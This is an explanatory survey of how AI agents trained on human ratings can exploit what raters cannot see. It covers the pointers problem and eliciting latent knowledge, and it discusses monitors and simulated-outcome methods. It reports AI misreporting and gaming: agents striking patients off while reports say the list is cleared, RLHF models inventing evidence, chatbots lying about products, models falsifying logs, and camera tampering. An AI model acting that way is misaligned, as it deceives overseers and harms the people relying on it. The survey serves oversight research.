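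Estimating B would be hard in any realistic task, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms probabilities over complete states of a complicated system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore models beliefs about features of the events instead. The theory assumes that the agent can't change what a state looks like to the rater, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes its own reports and could, for example, tell an investor that a shrinking portfolio is growing.

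### Leaving something out of the objective

In the cases so far, the agent struck patients off because that looked slightly better to the rater than treating them. If treatment were certain to reach everyone, the two plans would look the same, and the theory wouldn't predict which one the agent would choose. But treatment uses nurses, and an agent that strikes patients off can assign those nurses to work that the rater does see.

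*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of trade-off. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The agent's objective, or proxy, includes only some of them. A resource constraint limits the attributes jointly, and each has a lowest possible level.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The person cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If each attribute starts at 5, the total is 20. An agent told to maximise only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, so the total falls to 14.1.

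The first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in the proxy. The harm depends on how low the missing attributes can go. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's welfare ends up below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for any choice of proxy attributes and any algorithm the agent uses.

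The result depends on the details the rater sees and those the rater cannot see sharing resources. If treating patients took no resources from what the rater sees, this argument would give the agent no reason to stop treating them. The result also assumes that the agent keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go. In the recommendation example, the person's utility can rise at first and fall only later, so an agent that stopped early might do some good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly cites the work alongside other proposals to limit how strongly AI systems optimise.

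Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the agent keeps every missing attribute exactly as it was, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The outcome then improves steadily if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough. Combining the two approaches can reach the best possible state.

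These remedies are less useful for raters who read coarse descriptions. In the model, the person sees the full state before choosing a new proxy. A clinic manager who reads only "The waiting list is cleared" wouldn't know that treatment had stopped, so would have no reason to add treatment to the objective. Keeping missing attributes fixed doesn't require the manager to notice anything, but the agent would have to know which attributes to protect.

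### Tests with people and language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for these effects in real people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with access to the passage then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The researchers compared the models' outputs before and after RLHF.

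Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but it hardly made the models more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people approved also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task with one of two reward models, and by 18.3 points on the programming task. The trained models invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

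In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, another team (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later inspected the code for the reading task and found serious problems. The reward models never received the passage. The model in training received only the passage's opening, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model couldn't learn to be right, so it could raise its reward only by being more persuasive.

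Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reading setups. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the problem statements in the programming task had been cut short, but they didn't retrain those models.

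The original team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long documents either. This is a reasonable way to study coarse descriptions, and the large rise in accuracy with full passages suggests that what the judge sees matters a great deal. But the experiment is a poor test of Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the agent knows more than the rater, because the model usually didn't know the answer either. The programming task is closer to the theory, since the reward came from passing only the two simplest tests for each problem, and the model could see most of the problem statements in full.

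*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. This supports the assumption that raters judge partly by what they believe about the agent. It also means engineers can't treat B as fixed, even for one rater.

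*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a language model from the same reinforcement learning run. The researchers gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, then measured how often the copies broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. The beliefs had little effect on the early version's behaviour and much more on the late one's. Lang and colleagues' agents need no beliefs about the rater, because training alone selects for whatever looks good to the rater. A model that adjusts its honesty to what it thinks the grader rewards might also deceive raters in situations that training never covered.

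Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that engineers can't write out a belief matrix for open-ended tasks with language models. They train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and point out deception. A third model, the checker, reviews the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each claim the checker confirms. The researchers prove that the agent has no reason to deceive if the checker is accurate enough and the expected penalty is larger than what deception gains from the rater's errors. At the clinic, a penalty above 29.7 would meet their condition, though anything over 0.7 would stop this agent from striking people off.

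They tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a role-playing task, it reduced deception by 26.0% more than the best alternative. On a simulated shopping site, it improved the rate of success without deception by 39.8%. It also worked when the monitor was clearly weaker than the agent. But the monitor needs a complete record of the agent's actions. If the clinic's system recorded only that names had left the list, the monitor would have no more information about the patients than the rater has.

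## Matching the rater's concepts to the agent's world model

The clinic's rater cares about treatment, but the agent's learned world model may have no variable for it. The model might predict prescriptions, phone calls and blood pressure readings accurately from thousands of internal quantities that match no human concept.

### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Wentworth argues that people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which a world model infers but nobody observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent in this sense, because our eyes and ears detect only light and sound. People also want these things to be good in fact, not just to look good. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even without ever finding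 out.

Suppose an AI system shows us snapshots of possible worlds and asks us to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so we rank that world about as high as a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, pictures of mass graves have reached the news, and we rank those worlds low. The system could conclude that we prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

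Wentworth argues that ranking the system's actions instead of the snapshots wouldn't solve this, because we can't predict everything an action will lead to and our world models may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into our models at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

The genocide case is another example of an agent maximizing apparent return, but Wentworth's other main case, about ghosts, raises a new problem. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy, and wouldn't settle for a false belief that they are. If there are no ghosts, the agent has nothing to make happy. An agent that adopts this person's world model will make bad predictions, but a better world model may contain nothing that the person's values refer to.

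### Ways to carry values across

The ghost case is less troubling if we don't expect people to rank everything. We can treat values as a partial order, which leaves some pairs of states unranked. A person's ranking then covers only the distinctions their own concepts make. This fits the Jeffrey-Bolker view, which doesn't require a list of complete outcomes. Wentworth makes the related point that people can compare two options by looking only at what each would change, without evaluating the whole world. But a partial order doesn't help with the hidden genocide, because we do have a preference there, and the agent still has to find out which of its variables that preference is about. The agent also needs a rule for choosing between states that people haven't ranked.

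A more hopeful reply is that different world models will often contain the same concepts. Wentworth expects that even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, since examining one tree helps to predict others. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe, but use different latent variables, must have variables such that one agent's are a function of the other's. Roughly, a variable meets the conditions if it explains why separate parts of the data are related and can be worked out from each part alone. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

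Treatment at an ordinary clinic is a good candidate, since it leaves traces in the pharmacy's orders, the nurses' rotas and the patients' health. A concealed genocide is a worse candidate, because its perpetrators have removed many of the traces. So the guarantee may be weakest for the facts a rater is most likely to miss.

If the concepts don't match exactly, we can try to translate between them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a method for an agent that replaces its old world model with a new one. The method assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states, then values the new state at the probability-weighted average of the old states' values. For example, suppose the clinic gives everyone on the list a three-minute phone call and a leaflet, but the manager's concepts include only "treated", worth 10, and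 "struck off", worth −20. If the method assigns 80% to "treated" and 20% to "struck off", the new state is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

De Blanc chooses the map by comparing the structure of the two models, so that each can stand in for the other and both make similar predictions about sensory data. This could favour the wrong map, because if the clinic forges its treatment records, mapping that state to "treated" still predicts the records. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggests a stricter rule: every world model the agent considers must be a more detailed version of one loose model that defines the person's values. The agent can then always look up the value of a detailed state, but it can never give up the loose model.

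People could also choose the translation themselves. A family that leaves out food for its ancestors' ghosts might learn that there are no ghosts and decide that remembering the dead was what mattered, or it might drop the custom. On this view, the right translation is the one people would endorse after learning what the agent has learned and thinking it over. They could even decide to trust the agent's judgement over their own, as a manager might trust a doctor to judge whether a patient was treated properly. But people's conclusions may depend on how someone explains the facts to them, and the facts first have to be extracted from the agent's world model in terms they understand.

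### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report such facts. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

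The proposal is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers for cases simple enough that they are sure what happened. Two quite different reporters would fit these answers perfectly:

- A direct translator finds the variables in the predictor that correspond to the diamond and answers from them.
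- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, and by design the training data contains no such cases. If the training data does contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces them.

At the clinic, engineers could train a reporter on cases where the rater has checked every patient's record. If the agent later forges records so well that no rater would notice, a direct translator will report that the patients went untreated, while a human simulator will report that they were treated.

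Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the translator and looked for a case in which each would fail:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and supply the answers | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | The reporter could simulate a more thorough observer |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more | People can then label harder cases | The predictor may learn things that would take far more computing power to explain |
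| Penalise complex reporters | The simulator has to contain a person's whole world model | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, but simulation doesn't |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Reasoning as a person would may not take long |
| Penalise reporters that use the predictor's final results | The simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice a theft |

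They rejected a proposal as soon as they found one plausible case where it failed, so some of these methods might still work on real systems. They were most hopeful about penalising slow reporters, since well-chosen training questions might give the translator a large enough advantage. They also considered having people adopt the most accurate world model that training could find. In the worst case, that model would have no variable for "diamond", and Wentworth's problem would return.

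The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal to compare two worlds with identical camera footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But if engineers can't tell which world is which, they can reward only the difference, and a reporter could earn that reward by responding to an irrelevant hidden fact.

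### An impossibility result

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu hoped for significant progress within a year towards solving the problem or understanding why it is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues made progress towards understanding why it is hard in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

Here, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own world model. In suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests rewarding correct answers. But if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on the training objective under any change in conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.

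Even with perfect feedback, an agent may learn to predict the evaluator's judgement instead of the truth. Suppose engineers train an agent to judge whether computer code is correct, and every training label is right. The agent might learn to predict whether the code works, or what a human engineer would say about it. The two policies differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the agent that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method doesn't favor any one agent among those that perform equally well in training.

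The theorem shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, but offer no solution of their own. Their proof assumes that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so an agent that shared all our concepts could still learn to imitate our judgement.

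*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also study the problem, using language models that withhold information. For one dataset in the second study, the researchers took dishonest answers from models instructed to deceive and had a language model rewrite them to admit the deception. Such work can test whether a method gets a model to reveal information it is withholding. This task is easier than the vault problem because the researchers already know the secret and can put it into words.

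### Values as sums of features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré instead use the rater's answers to infer how much the rater values each of several high-level features, then apply those values to the features that a course of events actually has. They don't ask the agent to report anything.

The ontology λ gives the strength of each feature ω in each course of events s. The rater assigns a reward R(ω) to each feature, and the true return is the weighted sum:

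G(s) = Σ λ(s, ω) × R(ω)

The rater doesn't see s, only an observation o, such as a sentence or a video. The feature belief ε(o, ω) is how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present, so the rater's score for o is

G_obs(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) × R(ω)

Engineers are assumed to know λ and ε but not R. Ordinary reward functions are a special case in which the features are the individual steps an agent can take, and a feature's strength is how often that step occurs, with later occurrences counting for less.

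The clinic needs only two features, the share of the list that the clinic has treated and the share it has struck off. With rewards of 10 and −20, they reproduce all the returns we have been using:

| What happens, or what the rater reads | Treated | Struck off | Return or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic treats everyone | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| The clinic strikes everyone off | 0 | 1 | −20 |
| The clinic treats half the patients | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
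| "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| "The list is halved" | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

Now suppose we have the scores for the two sentences but not the rewards. "Halved" gives 0.5 × R(treated) = 5, so R(treated) is 10. "Cleared" then gives 9.5 + 0.05 × R(struck off) = 8.5, so R(struck off) is −20. We can therefore infer the value of striking everyone off from the rater's scores, even though the rater has never knowingly seen it happen.

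When each course of events had its own unrelated reward, the rater's answers also fitted a return of 8 for treating everyone and 18 for striking everyone off. The features rule that out, because treating half the patients would then be worth 4, but the rater scores it at 5.

### When the scores are enough

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the rater's scores determine every return, so that no ambiguity is left. In their notation, the ambiguity is

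Λ(ker ℰ ∩ 𝒱)

The table ℰ holds the rater's feature beliefs, and its kernel contains every change to the rewards that leaves all scores unchanged. The set 𝒱 contains the rewards that engineers consider possible, and Λ turns rewards into returns. The model is complete if every change in both ker ℰ and 𝒱 also leaves all returns unchanged.

There is a simple test that guarantees completeness. For every possible course of events, we must be able to produce its true feature strengths by adding and subtracting multiples of the rater's feature beliefs. If engineers allow any rewards at all, a model is complete only if it passes. At the clinic, striking everyone off has strengths (0, 1), and

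(0, 1) = 20 × (0.95, 0.05) − 38 × (0.5, 0)

Its return is therefore 20 × 8.5 − 38 × 5 = −20. The large multiples amplify errors in the scores, so an error of 0.1 in the score for "cleared" would change the return by 2.

The method is also sensitive to the assumption that values are weighted sums. Suppose clearing the whole list has an extra benefit, so treating everyone is worth 11, while treating half is still worth 5. The rater would score "cleared" at 0.95 × 11 − 1 = 9.45. Engineers who assumed a weighted sum would infer that striking everyone off is worth −1 instead of −20. Lang and Forré leave models without this assumption to later work.

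Their main theory also assumes that raters can give each observation a numerical score. If raters only compare observations, engineers learn only that "cleared" beats "halved" by 3.5, which would also fit a reward of 7 for both features. In this example, a third report, "The list is unchanged", would remove the ambiguity. It has neither feature, so it is worth 0, and engineers can work out the other two scores from comparisons with it.

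Suppose the rater never suspects that a clinic would strike patients off, and so reads "cleared" as (1, 0) and scores it at 10. Neither report now provides any information about striking patients off, so the scores fit a reward of −20 as well as a reward of 50. We can fix this by adding a third report, "The clinic has struck ten of its hundred patients off untreated; the rest still wait." The rater reads this as (0, 0.1) and scores it at −2, which gives a reward of −20. The rater is still wrong about what "cleared" may conceal, but the engineers can now assign the correct reward to striking patients off.

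Lang and Forré make the same point with computer code. If a rater overlooks a security flaw in one program and never sees a flaw they recognise, the inferred return may reward flaws. Adding one program with a flaw the rater notices fixes this. Raters can miss some problems as long as each kind of problem appears somewhere in a form they recognise. This is much easier to arrange for problems engineers have already thought of.

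Restricting the possible rewards can also remove ambiguity. In another of their examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a 2 × 2 grid, and the rater sees the grid edge-on. The rater can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images, so a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in every score. If engineers assume that mirror images have equal rewards, the ambiguity disappears.

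### Covering an unknown belief model

Engineers usually won't know which features a rater has in mind, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute model that covers the rater's. A substitute covers the rater's model if, whatever rewards the rater assigns to their own features, some allowed rewards for the substitute's features produce exactly the same returns and scores. If the substitute is also complete, any rewards that reproduce the rater's scores will give the correct returns, so engineers don't have to identify the rater's features.

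A substitute covers the rater's model if a linear translation expresses each of the rater's features as a weighted sum of the substitute's. The same translation must convert the substitute's feature strengths for what actually happened into the rater's true feature strengths, and the strengths inferred from each observation under the substitute into what the rater believes.

For example, a substitute for the clinic might have separate features for patients treated in person, treated by phone and struck off. The rater's "treated" is the sum of the first two. If the substitute maps "cleared" to (0.57, 0.38, 0.05) and "halved" to (0.3, 0.2, 0), these translate to (0.95, 0.05) and (0.5, 0). Both match the rater's beliefs, so the substitute covers the rater's model.

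It isn't yet complete, though. Rewards of 10, 10 and −20 reproduce both scores, but so do 12, 7 and −20. A third report, that the clinic has treated half the patients by phone, would resolve this ambiguity. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so a more detailed model may require answers about more varied observations.

The requirement to match the rater's beliefs is easy to violate. Suppose the substitute uses the agent's knowledge of clinics and assigns "cleared" a 50% chance of treatment. "Halved" still implies a reward of 10 for treatment. "Cleared" now gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × R(struck off) = 8.5, so engineers would conclude that striking everyone off is worth 7. They would be misinterpreting the rater's approval, because the 50% reflects how clinics actually behave rather than what the rater believes.

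The method therefore needs a kind of human simulator. In the vault example, simulating a person's conclusions was a failure because the simulator replaced an honest report. Here, engineers use the simulated beliefs only to interpret the rater's scores, then judge the agent's behaviour by a separate account of what happened.

### A proposal using foundation models

Lang and Forré suggest building both parts from foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind chatbots and other systems. One copy would take everything that happened as input, and its activations would serve as the ontology. An adapted copy would take only what the rater saw, and its activations would represent the rater's beliefs. Engineers would fit a linear reward function that predicts the rater's scores from the adapted copy's activations, then apply it to the first copy's activations.

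They give two reasons to think a suitable translation exists. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in the activations of such models. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into a few active features at a time, also often find features that people can interpret. This evidence is encouraging but falls short of what the theory requires. A sparse autoencoder usually sets weak feature readings to zero, so its features aren't exactly a linear function of the activations. More importantly, finding some recognisable features doesn't show that every feature the rater cares about is there.

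The first copy must also be capable enough to detect those features, including ones the rater can't judge, such as whether a difficult proof is correct. Lang and Forré therefore assume a very capable model.

They consider simulating the rater's beliefs the most speculative step, and suggest three ways to do it:

- Use the same model for both parts, in tasks where the rater lacks information and greater ability wouldn't help to fill the gap.
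- Add an instruction such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator".
- Use an earlier version of the model from partway through training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as a person.

The first option is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model sees only what the rater saw while it learns from the rater's answers. This is easy to try, but hiding the same information from both isn't enough. At the clinic, the rater and the model could read the same sentence and still disagree about how likely treatment is, as in the example where striking everyone off came out at 7. Telling a model to think like a person might change what it writes without changing its activations. Lang and Forré cite studies in which activations sometimes revealed whether a statement was true even when the model's answer was false. An earlier version of a model may have blind spots,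 but we have no particular reason to expect them to match the rater's.

Fitting the reward function to comparisons would cause a further problem, because comparisons leave an unknown constant in the scores. The constant is harmless if the feature strengths always add up to the same total, but the activations of foundation models generally don't.

Lang and Forré didn't test the proposal in the paper, but they described experiments that could. Engineers could start with simulated raters whose features and beliefs they know, in tasks small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly, and compare the results with those of a reward model that is given everything during training. They could also test the belief step separately, by training a sparse autoencoder on the full model and applying it to the copy meant to represent the rater's beliefs. If the rater doesn't suspect that "cleared" might mean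 "struck off", the feature for striking people off should be inactive when that copy processes the sentence.

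## Showing raters outcomes simulated by a world model

The clinic's rater, who reads only "The clinic's waiting list is cleared", has to guess how it was cleared. An agent that plans with a world model already predicts what each plan would do to the people on the list, so engineers could turn those predictions into something the rater can watch or read. A rater who sees staff delete a hundred names from a spreadsheet won't think the patients were treated.

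Simulation also lets people judge events that have never happened, including accidents nobody would want to stage. But a simulated outcome is still a description, because it is limited to what the world model predicts, and raters see only the part of that prediction shown on screen.

### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an early method of this kind, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It begins with recordings of behaviour in the real environment, which train a generative model. This model gives every possible trajectory τ a probability, built up from its starting state and each later step:

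p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

If the states are images, an encoder compresses each one into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns predicted numbers back into images that a person can look at.

The user then labels each step of a simulated clip as good, unsafe or neutral. Engineers give each label a fixed reward, such as 1, −1 and 0. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The reward for a new step is the average of the fixed rewards, weighted by the ensemble's probabilities. A step that the ensemble rates 60% likely to be good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe gets a reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

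Ideally, the algorithm would ask for whichever label would most improve the agent's later performance. That is too hard to calculate, so Reddy and colleagues search for four kinds of clip instead:

| What the algorithm looks for | Reason for asking about it |
|---|---|
| The networks disagree most about the labels | The answer is likely to change the reward model |
| The predicted reward is highest | The reward model may be overrating bad behaviour |
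| The predicted reward is lowest | The data needs more examples of unsafe states |
| The clip differs most from those already labelled | The data should cover many kinds of behaviour |

The high-reward clips let the user see a loophole before any agent has used it, whereas raters in the Atari experiments could correct loopholes only afterwards.

An unrestricted search may produce clips that make no sense to a person. The algorithm therefore maximises

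J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how well the clip fits one of the four aims, and the constant λ sets how much realism counts. With λ = 0, a clip may show impossible events. With a very high λ, it can show only what the generative model considers likely, which may rule out the most informative cases. The best setting varied. Strict realism worked best in a car-racing game, where users would find strange images hard to label. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits. In a simple navigation task, which the researchers had designed to need unrealistic clips, only λ = 0 worked.

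Once the reward model is ready, the agent uses model predictive control, carrying out only the start of its best plan before planning again.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the test. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered them. Two baseline methods collected judgements only on states that an agent had visited in training. They didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

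The test was very favourable to ReQueST. The labels came from simulated users who made no mistakes, and the baselines had almost no chance of reaching the trap during training. When the researchers let a baseline query random positions across the map, it also learned, but more slowly. Much of the benefit in this task therefore came from being able to query unvisited places, and the four kinds of query sped up learning.

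### Trials with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with people. Their agent had a first-person view of a platform and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform to record data for the world model. Judging the simulated clips took only 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 had especially high or low predicted rewards.

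For comparison, the researchers trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the platform more than 900 times first. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. When the researchers deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe. Raters had marked the agent down for getting close to the edge, so it could learn to keep away even though the world model's training data contained no falls.

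In another version, the distance between two blocks indicated the agent's reward. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent learned from curves on which the contractors had given low scores for going near the blocks, and was the only agent that could do the task.

The world model was the weakest part of the system. Simulated apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a zero when they couldn't make out what was happening. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that the poor picture quality harmed both the feedback and the agent's planning. In principle, engineers could also test a finished agent in the simulation before releasing it, but these world models weren't accurate enough.

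A second weakness was that raters watched whole clips while the reward model scored one frame at a time. A single frame can't show that the agent has just eaten an apple. The researchers therefore added a bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then dropped suddenly, as it would when a nearby apple disappeared. The agent sometimes earned this bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. So a detailed simulation doesn't help much if the reward model receives a coarser description than the rater did.

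ReQueST is also slow to find clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* introduces DROPJ, in which a person plays inside the learned simulator and deliberately makes some mistakes. In a car-racing game, five minutes of play produced enough clips, whereas ReQueST needed about 242 minutes of computing to produce the clips for its best model. With the same kind of labels, the clips from human play also led to better driving, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06).

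In DROPJ, raters then give reasons with their comparisons. They say whether each of two clips is safe, and choose between them only if both are. If only one is safe, the reward model's target is a 100% chance that the rater prefers it. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% target corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, while a 100% target pushes the scores apart without limit. Safety therefore influences the fitted rewards more than speed does.

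*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* reports that, after 500 comparisons, the car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on comparisons without reasons. It also drove more cautiously, and earned significantly less reward than a car trained on comparisons that allowed ties. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the researchers gave each hazard its own weight. Lowering the weight on collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them.

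The method worked even with a poor simulator. When the researchers cut the number of recorded drives from 600 to 25, the world model could barely reproduce a turn, yet the car still drove nearly as safely. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. Errors in the answers about safety did more damage, and performance collapsed once more than about 15% of those answers were wrong. Two people who labelled the same 600 pairs both skipped 172, partly because the simulation had produced nonsense. Where both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others.

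These results depend on hazards that people can recognise on sight, such as a cliff edge or a patch of grass. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems might tamper with things in ways people can't recognise, even when they see it happen.

### Judging advice in hindsight

The consequences of advice are hard to see because they depend on what someone does with it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that help people choose products. Companies usually ask for feedback at the end of the conversation, when customers can only predict how a purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's answers influence that prediction. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a world model simulates the customer's decision and its result, and the rater sees both before giving feedback.

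Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and s the true state of the world, including what the products are really like. EU(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. Liang and colleagues define two values:

- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the customer's own beliefs about s.
- Hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the world model's probabilities for s.

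The customer's state of mind matters to both because it determines what they buy. A misled customer still buys the wrong product in the simulation, but the simulation then shows that the product was wrong.

Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product lacks something the customer needs, and no purchase at 0. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best buy scores 1. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none on sale has it. The chatbot says that one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true and that the price is the best available. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but an accurate world model gives a hindsight value of −1:

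| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One television has 8K (false) | Buys it | 0.8 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training rewards the lie when it uses foresight and the truth when it uses hindsight. The foresight value is a kind of apparent return. The bootstrapped return relies on the rater's own estimate of the future, which the simulation replaces.

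The researchers created three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, which the chatbot could see but the customer couldn't. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and judged the conversations, so all the training feedback came from AI. It compared 11,000 pairs of conversations for each task. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are small and old by current standards.

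The simulated customer learned only some facts about the outcome in the partial hindsight version, as a real customer would, and all of them in the oracle hindsight version. After ordinary training on the shopping task, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. After training with partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the true utility was 0.18. Oracle hindsight also brought satisfaction and utility close together.

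A simulation has to stop somewhere, so Liang and colleagues work out how much the missing future can matter. If the rater sees N steps after the decision, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. The result covers outcomes that stop too early, but it assumes the steps the rater sees are correct.

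### The study of 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with ordinary training and one trained with partial hindsight, on 200 people recruited online. Participants needed a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

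| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots got almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Customers of the ordinary chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, which scores 0. People's immediate ratings were significantly correlated with their true utility for the hindsight chatbot but not for the ordinary one.

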